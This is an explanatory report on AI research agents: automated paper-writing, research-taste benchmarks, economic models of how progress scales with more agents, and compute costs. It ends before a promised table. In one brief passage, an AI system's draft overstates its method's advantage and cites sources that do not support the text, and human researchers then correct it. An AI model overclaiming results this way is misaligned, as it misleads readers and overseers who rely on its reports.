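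A score of zero out of 135 makes the agents look worse than they are, because a submission fails if it misses a single item. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the items on the scientists' checklists for completeness and success. If a checklist had 30 items and the agent had an independent 84% chance of passing each, it would pass them all about once in 190 attempts. Nobody knows how human scientists would do under the same rules, since no one has pursued these directions. The looser 90% standard is more informative, but even by that standard GPT-6 Astra met the success conditions on only four of the 15 problems.

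### A paper that passed review

The best-known success with open-ended research, however, is The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities that goes from an idea to a finished paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, but the experiment it describes dates from 2025 and used models available then. OpenAI's o3 came up with the ideas and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code.

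Given a broad theme, the system generates a set of research ideas, searches the literature and discards any idea that is too close to existing work. It then writes and runs experiments. If the code crashes, or a model that inspects the plots flags them as misleading, the system marks that version of the experiment as broken and may try to repair it. Otherwise it can extend the version in several directions at once. The system works in stages, first getting a prototype working, then tuning the settings, running the main experiments, and finally removing or varying parts of the method to see which ones matter. The best version from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. The system then writes the paper section by section from its notes, looks up references, and passes the result to an automated reviewer.

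The team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading AI conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the submissions came from an AI but not which ones. Two of the papers scored too low for acceptance. The third scored 6, 7 and 6, which was high enough, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

This shows that a system built on 2025 models could turn an idea into a paper that reviewers found acceptable, with no person changing a word. That is an achievement, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so one acceptance out of three is below average. Three typical papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance if the decisions were independent. The workshop also specialised in negative results, which the successful paper reported. The main conference accepted 32% of its submissions, and the team's researchers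 judged that none of the three papers was good enough for it.

People also picked out the most promising ideas, experiments and drafts. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, but among many others and at a higher cost. Even so, somebody had to recognise the good ones, whereas on a scored problem the test does this automatically.

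A more demanding venue has accepted machine-written work, though with more human help. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the company Intology reported that its system Zochi got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language research. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia (UBC), who helped develop The AI Scientist, predicted that such systems could form "entire scientific communities of AI agents" in which each discovery builds on earlier ones (UBC, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, 2026). The workshop experiment did not test this, because no paper had to build on another.

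### Narrow ideas and short-sighted search

Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same developers, write in *The Agentic Scientist* that fully autonomous research agents have a limited "ideation radius", so their ideas stay close to where they started. They also find that the agents' search is short-sighted hill climbing, like that of Karpathy's agent, and can amount to little more than adjusting settings.

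Their new system tries to counter this by separating thinking from doing. One agent reads the results so far and must write down a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, a plan, and a list of checks before it may run anything. Another agent then carries out the plan. Several pairs work in parallel and share their conclusions. The system can wipe its memory at intervals so that old results don't influence every new idea.

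The clearest success came with a good deal of human help. Researchers chose an unusual topic, a way of training neural networks without the standard method of passing errors backwards through the network, and set rules for what would count as a valid solution. The system extended the technique from two categories to many and found several changes that made it more stable. The researchers then moved the work into a new domain, checked the results, and corrected the draft. They changed a claim that the system's method "significantly exceeds" a rival to "performs on par", and removed citations that did not support the text. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper as a talk, though one of the three reviewers leaned towards rejection.

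Without such help, the system did best when it had a score to improve. In one project, it worked on a method that turns long documents into small add-ons for a language model. The method tended to mix up facts from different parts of a document. Redesigning the architecture and adding training objectives left accuracy at or below 52%. The system then found that the add-ons had to be combined differently for each question. Making that change raised accuracy to 91%, and two smaller changes brought it to 98%. The system had worked out what the problem was, rather than just adjusting settings. But the test was artificial, as the model had to find a four-digit number in a long text.

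Another project, on training a model to solve mathematics problems, fits the diagnosis better. The system raised test accuracy from 48% to as much as 68%, and Lange and colleagues report that the gains came from combining known techniques. They also varied the number of parallel workers. Two workers matched a single worker's best score in less than half the time, but four did no better than two, possibly because they pursued similar small improvements. With only three runs per setup, this is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that adding agents will cure narrow thinking.

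### Will the gap last?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is the shadow evaluations, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped to lead. Such a gap is plausible because developers can train a model by rewarding it for correct answers, and an automatic test supplies millions of those rewards at little expense, but no such test exists for good research judgment. Narayanan argues in a separate note that people can hand AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, which leaves them with the hard-to-formalise work between those tasks.

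The other view is that these limits will soon be out of date, because each result describes only the models tested at the time. The shadow evaluations covered only papers by Opus 4.8, and in *Into the Unknown*, five of the other eight models met a larger share of the items on the scientists' checklists than Opus 4.8 did. The AI Scientist's papers have scored higher with each generation of models, at least according to its automated reviewer. Narayanan grants that the weaknesses found in the shadow evaluations could soon disappear.

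The evidence does not show that the gap is "growing". Showing that would require measuring open-ended research at two different times, and the shadow evaluations so far cover a few weeks of one summer. *Into the Unknown* comes closest to a comparison over time because it includes older and newer models from the same companies. Between Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra, the number of papers that passed at least 90% of the integrity items rose from 0 to 13 out of 15. The number that met at least 90% of the scientists' conditions for success rose from 0 to 4.

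Both numbers are improving, but the agents have learned to keep accurate records much faster than they have learned to produce the science. This is roughly what the first view predicts, since a program can check whether a number matches a log. However, there were only 15 problems, and going from none to four is still progress.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations regularly, which would be a better test. Kirgis and colleagues named GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 for the next round. OpenAI and Anthropic have already released successors to all three.

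## Can agents tell which experiments are worth running?

The agents in the shadow evaluations could run hundreds of experiments, but they dropped promising ideas after tests too small to show whether they worked. They lacked research taste, the skill of choosing questions and experiments that are worth the effort. One part of research taste is choosing a problem, which a researcher may then spend years on. The other is choosing each next experiment within that problem, which includes deciding what the last result meant. A student can be excellent at choosing experiments and still spend a whole doctorate on a question that didn't need answering.

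### What a good choice is worth

Suppose 5% of one researcher's experiments succeed and 1% of another's. To get ten successes, the first needs about 200 experiments and the second about 1,000, so the second uses five times as much compute for the same output.

How much this matters depends on how long each experiment takes. With five-minute trials like those of Karpathy's agent, one success takes an hour and 40 minutes of chip time at the 5% rate and a little over eight hours at the 1% rate, so either researcher could have a result overnight. If each experiment takes three weeks and they must run one after another, the better researcher needs a little over a year per success and the other almost six. Running the experiments in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the bill.

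Poor choices also make a larger share of apparent discoveries false. Suppose a test passes every idea that works and one in twenty of those that don't. In 1,000 experiments, the better researcher gets 50 real successes and about 48 false ones. The other gets 10 real successes and about 50 false ones, so only about one in six of the apparent discoveries is real.

This is easy to fix if results can be scored cheaply and reliably. The second researcher repeats the 60 apparent successes, which adds 6% to the cost, and is left with the 10 real ones and two or three false ones. Running many experiments can then make up for choosing them poorly. But if the only way to judge a result is for an expert to spend a day reading the paper, reviewing the first 1,000 takes about four working years, and a second expert may well repeat the first one's mistakes.

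### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they code. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the results. The first model then decides what to try next, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time. The eight problems are secret, but they include selecting training text and making a model resist hostile prompts.

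Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, to work under the same conditions without AI help in designing experiments. At least two tried each problem, and the best human attempt became the baseline. The measure is a "compute multiplier":

chip hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip hours the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was more efficient than the best experts, though by an uncertain amount. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

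The quality of the final results has risen far more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. Models now reach an expert's score much sooner, but they haven't exceeded it by nearly the same factor.

Experts were still better at judging whether a result was real or just noise. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The better models did repeat borderline experiments in the NanoGPT contest, where a record required eight runs, so the lack of repeats may be partly a matter of habit.

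Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions, and none contained an invented component, meaning one that does not exist in the literature. Most tuned a known recipe or combined known parts. The experts didn't invent anything either. They combined known parts in 72% of their submissions, tuned a known recipe in 20% and modified a known part in 8%. Forty hours on one chip may be a poor setting for invention.

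A more serious limit is that Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems. The experts had worked with the score, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with experts who also lacked it, and four problems are too few to rule out chance. Still, a fall of about half is what one would expect if much of the model's skill lies in responding to a score. Without one, Opus 5 built its own test, often from public data that it guessed would resemble the hidden data. The older Opus 4.5 mostly tested its work on a part of the training data it had set aside, and the results often predicted the real score poorly.

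Researchers with good taste can also skip some experiments by predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. The latest models have closed about half the gap between naively guessing that the score won't change and the best prediction that random variation allows.

### Choosing the problem

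Researchers can't use a score to choose which problem to take up, so tests of this skill tend to rely on expert opinion. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The team gave the model 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's research fellowship. For each one, the model worked out what question might have prompted it, then wrote new proposals to answer that question. The final set had 45 questions with three proposals each.

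Four researchers read the proposals for each question. Each first scored every proposal alone, from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To check whether the judgments were reliable, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion.

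Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of the judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence. Discussion and strong confidence each made little difference alone. Agreement was 59% for strongly confident judgments before discussion and 49% for all judgments after it.

The transcripts help explain why experts disagree so much. In 17% of disagreements, one expert had misread the proposal, which a discussion can quickly fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, which only an experiment can settle. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

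For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and used no proposal in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs. Researchers outside the discussion scored the same proposal higher 77% of the time, which is the estimate of human performance.

The models had to identify which proposal in each of 92 pairs the researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing correctly 60% of the time. The others scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly better than guessing. Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on this many pairs, so Fable 5's result is marginal. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. No other model improved consistently with extra reasoning.

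Baig and colleagues found two biases in the models. Swapping the order of the proposals could shift a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%, according to the online version of *TASTE*. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18.

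Being newer did not help Opus 5, which came out after Fable 5 and was among the models that did not clearly beat guessing. A score below 50% could be bad luck on a small test, or it could come from a consistent preference for proposals that the researchers disliked. Fable 5 seems to have had such a preference when both proposals answered the same question.

The comparison with people is not quite fair. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgments. One of the benchmark's developers agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The researchers also judged quickly, spending about ten minutes per proposal on reading and discussion combined.

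Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar contrast between the two parts of taste in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Judging taste without a score

TASTE scores a model on its agreement with ten researchers, whether or not the proposals they liked would have worked. That is useful for building an assistant that gives feedback in place of a colleague, but a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem on a larger scale. Conference reviewers supplied the soundness scores for its 1,099 machine-learning proposals, and the NeurIPS experiments showed that reviewers often disagree.

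Some researchers have instead used how quickly a paper gathers citations as a stand-in for taste. This needs no panel of experts, and it roughly indicates how many people found the work useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at ranking 38 papers on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) by citation speed when given a description of each paper's core idea. A longer technical summary did not help.

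However, the test had no human score for comparison, and citations also depend on fashion and on how well known the authors are. Every paper in the set had at least 20 citations, so the test left out ideas that went nowhere, and avoiding such ideas is a large part of research taste.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities in broad direction but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This suggests that a population of agents would work in the same areas as a human field but try different things. The result is weaker evidence that the models' choices were worse, because a community's publications also reflect what its members already know how to do.

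*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) grades judgment by results on a smaller scale. It shows a model a task and the work so far, then has it choose between two possible next steps. The right answer is the step that led to the better outcome. This grading doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it only works for tasks whose outcome a program can grade.

### Does it matter, if every idea gets a trial?

Wen and colleagues write that if all that matters is how the agents' chosen directions turn out, it is debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity". Their own experience gives this some support, because the nine agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail and that a team relying on its taste might never have tried. They also note that a method that sounds very elegant, estimating the probability that each of the teacher's labels is correct, might do worse than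 simply training a model on its own answers.

But their development runs also show how much the choice of experiments matters when every idea gets a score. The agents did much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance than when they developed ideas as they went along. This was partly because many principled-sounding ideas did not work, and agents committed to them kept using compute on them after the first bad signs, when they would otherwise have redirected it.

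Wen and colleagues similarly argue that a search guided only by scores may abandon a whole direction when a training run collapses because of a wrong setting. An agent that reads the training log can correct the setting and try again. So even their agents relied on taste to choose the next experiment, although they didn't need much of it to choose a direction.

The argument for volume is weakest on open-ended questions, where outcomes are unclear or take a lot of resources to obtain. A thousand agents could start a thousand projects on the personality of language models, but none would produce a number for judging which project was worth doing. Someone with taste would have to read the results, so the agents would lose the advantage of not needing taste to choose projects.

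### Can agents learn it?

People seem to develop taste by seeing many experiments, their own and other people's, and noticing what tends to work. If so, agents should be able to learn it too, because they can run an enormous number of experiments. Wen and colleagues suggest training later agents on the logs of earlier ones, which record every promising idea that failed, while published papers usually leave these out. Jaffe and Sherburn think the leading companies may not yet be training models specifically to choose good experiments. In that case, the progress they measured is a by-product of general improvement, and direct training could speed it up.

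More thinking can substitute for some of that experience. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep reasoning while it waited for results, it started predicting scores in advance and setting conditions for stopping an experiment early. This cost 53% more money and made Opus 5 about 1.4 times as efficient with its compute, although an efficiency gain of that size could be chance.

But training needs right answers, and for choosing problems there is little to use except opinion. Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' preferences. Some models improved and others didn't, and the models' written justifications often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model trained this way could learn to please ten people without learning to recognise good research. In the discussion of *TASTE*, one of its developers expected models to become much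 better at choosing research whose results are easy to check, but was unsure how far that skill would carry over to research whose results are harder to check.

Agents could also learn the wrong lessons from small experiments, because some ideas that fail on small models may work on larger ones. Agents that learned to judge ideas by running thousands of small experiments a day could become very good at predicting what works on small models, and could learn to avoid ideas that work only on larger ones.

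## How much does progress speed up when researchers are added?

A laboratory whose researchers choose experiments poorly can try to compensate by adding more researchers, which is easy when they are software. How much this helps depends on whether the added researchers can do useful work that nobody else is doing. Economists have studied the same question in human research for decades, usually starting from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995.

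### The progress equation

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the state of knowledge. In software, economists usually measure it as efficiency, so A doubles when a new method gets the same result with half the computing power. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers or the money spent on them. The constant θ converts effort into growth.

The parallelisation exponent, λ, measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by 41%, and if λ is 0, adding researchers makes no difference. Economists call the loss when λ is below 1 "stepping on toes". It occurs because people who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work.

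The other exponent, β, describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate produced by the same effort halves each time A doubles. Computer chips are a well-known example of ideas getting harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the regular doubling of chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

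### A thousand times the effort

If a field suddenly has N times the effort, its rate of progress rises by a factor of N^λ:

| Increase in effort | Speed-up at λ = 0.3 | Speed-up at λ = 0.5 | Speed-up at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 100 times | 4 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 times | 8 | 32 | 126 |

At λ = 0.5, a thousand researchers make progress 32 times as fast as one, so each contributes about 3% of what a lone researcher would. If they all cost the same, each unit of progress costs 32 times as much as it would with a lone researcher, though a company racing its competitors might pay that.

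The exponent matters even more for someone with a deadline. Wen and colleagues wrote about compressing months of research into hours. Turning three months into one day is a 90-fold speed-up, which takes about 620 times the effort at λ = 0.7, 8,100 times at 0.5, and more than three million times at 0.3.

The equation also gives the time needed to repeat a stretch of a field's history. Its solution depends on R^λ added up over time, so at λ = 0.5 a workforce ten times the size does ten years of work in 10 ÷ √10, or about 3.2 years. The difficulty of ideas, β, doesn't affect this result because both workforces solve the same problems. A workforce a thousand times the size does the ten years of work in 15 months at λ = 0.3, just under four months at 0.5, and 29 days at 0.7.

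These figures assume that the human field would have stayed the same size. If the field had instead doubled every two years, a fixed workforce ten times the field's starting size would need about 8.5 years to match ten years of the field's work. AI companies have grown faster than that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has been growing about 2.3-fold a year.

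The calculation also assumes that the new researchers are as good as the old ones, that computing power and other resources grow along with their number, and that λ stays the same as the workforce grows. All three assumptions are doubtful for a thousand agents.

### What is λ?

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the equation to the whole US economy and to five areas of software:

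| Field | Measure of effort | λ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity, 1948–2014 | Research spending divided by wages | 1.33 (standard error 0.82) | 5.42 (2.51) |
| Stockfish, a chess program, 2013–2024 | Tests run per day | 0.39 (0.08) | 0.48 (0.07) |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.41 (90% range 0.29 to 6.02) | 0.99 (0.22 to 4.05) |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.48 (0.27 to 6.65) | 1.02 (0.21 to 3.91) |
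| Solvers for logic problems | Authors of papers | 2.14 (0.39 to 11.31) | 0.65 (0.14 to 2.89) |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | Authors of papers | 1.26 (0.22 to 5.77) | 1.29 (0.25 to 4.95) |

The last four rows contain very little information about λ. For each of those fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for progress, an average over 4 to 21 years. They combined it with a deliberately vague starting assumption that λ was about 1 but could be anywhere from 0.08 to 12.7. The data narrowed that range, but the results still allow a thousandfold increase in effort to bring anything from a modest gain to an implausibly large one.

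More years of data don't necessarily help us estimate λ, because research effort and knowledge tend to grow together. Suppose that both double every year in some field. The equation fits this history perfectly whether λ and β are both 1 or both 0.3. But a thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up progress a thousand times if the exponents are 1, and only eight times if they are 0.3. We can estimate only the ratio of the two exponents from steady growth, while the immediate effect of adding agents depends on λ alone.

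In the US data, research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of figures are worth about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean the effort they measured had no effect on productivity. Bloom's team avoided the problem by assuming that λ is 1, which gave them a β of about 3.1.

The best estimate comes from the chess engine Stockfish, because published measurements of its playing strength provide 255 data points and the number of tests its developers ran did not rise in step with the program's efficiency. The estimate is also unusually relevant to research agents because it measures effort in experiments instead of people. Taken literally, it implies that running a thousand times as many tests per day would speed up progress by a factor of about 15, with a plausible range from 5 to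 45.

That is a long extrapolation, since Stockfish's daily tests grew only about tenfold over the whole period. It is also unclear how much of the relationship is causal. People may run more tests when a project already looks promising, which could make the estimate too high or too low.

Studies of whole economies suggest a lower λ. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many earlier estimates and found an average of around 0.2. At that value, a thousandfold increase in researchers speeds up progress only fourfold. They also found some evidence of publication bias, and that λ was higher in studies that measured research effort by labour.

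Forecasters still have to choose a value for λ. *GATE* (2025), which models the economic effects of AI automation, uses 0.4 to calculate one of its settings for software research and 0.14 to calculate the next. A thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up progress 16-fold at the first value and less than threefold at the second.

The better evidence therefore suggests that the exponent λ is well below 1, and probably closer to 0.3 than to 0.7. But all of this evidence comes from human researchers, who share their results slowly and often keep them from competitors. λ could be higher for agents because they share more, or lower because copies of one model tend to think alike.

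### Can many weak researchers replace a strong one?

The equation counts effort on a single scale, so if one student does a hundredth as much as an expert, a hundred students equal the expert. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The shadow evaluations suggest a similar problem with agents, because a thousand agents that all give up on good ideas after small tests don't replace one researcher who persists.

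Tadepalli's alternative divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. Agents can take over the rest, and people can then move to the human-only tasks, but a shortage of human work still limits the total. If people work on a fraction h of the tasks and agents are unlimited, research effort can rise by at most a factor of

(1 ÷ h)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If it can't at all, σ is 0, and agents that do 80% of the tasks raise research effort at most fivefold. At Tadepalli's baseline value of 0.61, the limit is 62 times. The rate of progress rises by less, because the effort still has to go through the first equation. At λ = 0.5, even a 62-fold increase in effort speeds up progress only about eight times.

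Nobody knows σ well enough to rely on these numbers. Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83, and at 0.83 the limit for the same 80% would be about 13,000 times. The model is more useful for showing that the number of agents and the range of tasks they can do are separate quantities. Once a company has plenty of agents, it gains more from agents that can do another tenth of the tasks than from another thousand of the same agents.

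### Experiments that have to wait

Suppose a line of research takes thirty day-long experiments, and nobody can design one without seeing the result of the one before. The research takes thirty days whether the laboratory has one agent or a million. This constraint is called serial depth, and the progress equation does not account for it. At λ = 0.5, the equation predicts that a million agents would finish the thirty days of work in 43 minutes, even though the first experiment alone takes a day.

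Most projects mix dependent and independent work. Suppose a laboratory has those thirty experiments to run in order and another thousand that it can run at any time. One agent would need 1,030 days and ten agents would need 103. With 35 agents, one can run the thirty experiments in order while the others finish the rest, and the project takes thirty days. A thousand agents would also need thirty days, because those thirty experiments must still run one after another.

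Some research that is done sequentially could be done in parallel. In two days, Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes to a training script one after another, but only the 20 or so it kept changed the script that later trials started from. With enough chips, it could have tried dozens of changes at once and finished in about 20 five-minute rounds, plus thinking time. If the successful changes were independent, it could have found them all in one round.

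SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs across many chips, tried something like this with Karpathy's program. It gave one agent 16 chips, and the agent matched the best result of a simulated one-at-a-time search in about 8 hours instead of 72. In one round the agent tested six model widths, saw the trend and picked the best, which would have taken six rounds one at a time. A ninefold speed-up from 16 times the chips corresponds to a λ of 0.79, about twice the estimate for Stockfish. However, the company ran this demonstration itself, on five-minute experiments, and it added chips to one agent without adding any agents.

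Agents can also shorten a chain of experiments by running the possible next steps before the earlier results are in. If each experiment has two possible outcomes and the agents know what they would do after either, 511 one-day experiments run at the same time cover every path through the next nine steps. A thousand agents could then finish the thirty steps in four days. If each experiment has ten possible outcomes, the same agents can cover only three steps a day, and the work takes ten days. This doesn't help when a result suggests an experiment nobody had thought of, which is common in open-ended research.

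### Many independent tries

Agents that work separately on the same problem can at least give a laboratory more attempts to choose from. If the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the laboratory keeps only the best one, that attempt will on average be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean with 100 attempts, 3.24 with 1,000, and 3.85 with 10,000. A hundredfold increase in attempts, from 100 to 10,000, therefore improves the best one by only about 1.3 standard deviations.

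Building on a good result can help far more than making more attempts at once. If 100 agents each make an attempt, and all of them then start again from the best result, two rounds gain about 5 standard deviations from 200 attempts. A single round of 10,000 attempts, 50 times as many, gains 3.9. The two-round figure assumes that the second round's improvements are as large as the first's, which is optimistic because ideas get harder to find.

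The calculation also assumes that the laboratory can recognise the best attempt. If random error in the scores is as large as the real differences between attempts, the highest-scoring of 1,000 attempts is on average only 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in real quality. Copies of one model also tend to make similar attempts, so 1,000 of their attempts are worth less than 1,000 independent ones.

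Making many attempts helps more if a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest. Suppose that ideas at least twice as good are always a quarter as common. The best of N attempts then improves in proportion to the square root of N, so going from 100 attempts to 10,000 makes the best one ten times as good. Tuning a well-understood training script is probably closer to the bell curve, since nearly every change makes a small difference. Searching for a new kind of model may be more likely to turn up a few exceptionally valuable ideas, but each attempt also takes more resources to test.

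*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) models how many competing projects the US Air Force should fund at once. It builds on earlier work that suggested running several projects in parallel during the early, cheaper stages of development. The case for doing so was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance. AI agents suit this approach well because their early trials can be very cheap, but a trial that is too small may lead to the wrong project being dropped.

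### Is there a ceiling?

The progress equation implies that enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. He gives the example of trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, make and test improvements, probably several times.

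He therefore proposes that a field can use only a limited amount of effort at once. The limit depends on what he calls parallelisation technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide work, carry it out, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory is one example, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. In the equation, he replaces R with the smaller of R and this limit. If a field can use 1,000 agents, adding another 9,000 does not speed up progress until the limit rises.

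Trammell's main concern is a feedback loop in which AI improves itself. Suppose AI does all the research, and better algorithms let the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers. A then replaces R in the equation, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Tadepalli lists published estimates of the ratio λ ÷ β for software, with central values between 0.8 and 4. Most are above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress, but several have uncertainty ranges that include 1.

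With a ceiling, a ratio above 1 is no longer enough, and the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, it never gets in the way, and progress accelerates as the standard equation predicts.
- If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep increasing.

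Trammell thinks human research has usually had enough parallelisation technology for its researchers, but too few researchers. If so, historical data contain little information about the ceiling, because few fields have reached it. This is a good reason to distrust any estimate of λ that forecasters extend to a thousandfold increase in researchers, but it doesn't show that a thousand agents would be too many. The factory example is persuasive partly because ten minutes is so short. Over a year, the same factory could be improved many times and use far more engineers.

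### How to measure it

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Because every group starts from the same recipe and has the same amount of time, the comparison helps separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. If ten times the agents consistently make twice the progress, λ is about 0.3. If progress stops rising at 200 agents, that is the useful limit for that problem and those tools. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show whether the limit changes.

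Existing results cover only small parts of this experiment. Prime Intellect's 153 runs on the speedrun compared models, not population sizes. Lange and colleagues compared one, two and four parallel workers, but ran each setup only three times, which is too few to estimate λ.

As a human baseline, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. From preliminary runs, it also estimated that people become more cost-effective than agents above a budget of somewhere between zero and $3,000, so agents were the better buy only for small improvements, if at all. The models have improved since July, but a population test could measure the same threshold. If adding agents merely duplicates work, spending more on them will not raise it.

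A scored contest would still not test whether researchers can agree on which results to believe. On an open-ended question, they have to do this before they can build on those results, so the maximum speedup from adding researchers is likely to be lower than on the speedrun.

### What agents can do that people can't

Agents have several advantages that could give them a higher λ than human researchers. A new copy doesn't need years of training, and it can immediately load the project's code, experiment logs and current plans, which a new member of a human team may take months to learn. Trammell thinks that switching from people to machines could cause a large one-time jump in the number of researchers a project can use.

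Companies are also building better tools for coordinating agents, such as Anthropic's agent teams, which Trammell mentions. These divide a project among many agents so that the project can use more computing power at once. Human researchers leave to start competing companies, taking their knowledge with them and often repeating each other's work in secret. AI agents presumably won't do this, and some economic models suggest that this difference alone would greatly speed up technological development.

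Faster agents can shorten a chain of steps that must be done in order, which adding more agents can't do. Suppose each step takes a person six hours of thinking and coding, followed by a two-hour training run. An agent that thinks and codes 30 times faster finishes the step in 2.2 hours instead of eight, and the whole chain about 3.6 times as fast. It can also work through the night. But if the training run takes three weeks, saving about six hours hardly matters. Faster chips would shorten the run itself, and an agent with better research taste could skip some of the steps.

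A laboratory could therefore gain more from making its agents faster or better than from doubling their number, particularly when experiments are short and depend on earlier results. More agents help most when the work divides into many independent pieces and somebody can combine the results. Trammell points out that learning to divide the work better is itself a research problem, so raising the limit on gains from more agents also takes experiments, some of which must be run in sequence.

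## Is there enough computing power for the experiments?

The nine agents at Anthropic cost about $22 an hour each, experiments included. Running 10,000 of them around the clock would cost about $5.3 million a day, or $1.9 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending between them in 2026, going by the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The agents would cost about a quarter of 1% of that. The comparison is loose, because capital spending buys buildings and chips that last for years, but it suggests that such a company could afford to run 10,000 of these agents.

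Wen and colleagues ran very small experiments, though. Their agents fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters, and each run took less than two hours. The experiments would cost much more if the agents needed larger runs.

### What larger experiments cost

Training a model from scratch takes about a hundred times the computation if the model is ten times larger, because developers usually increase the amount of text in proportion to the model. The table below uses Jaffe and Sherburn's assumed price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. It leaves out the cost of running the agents.

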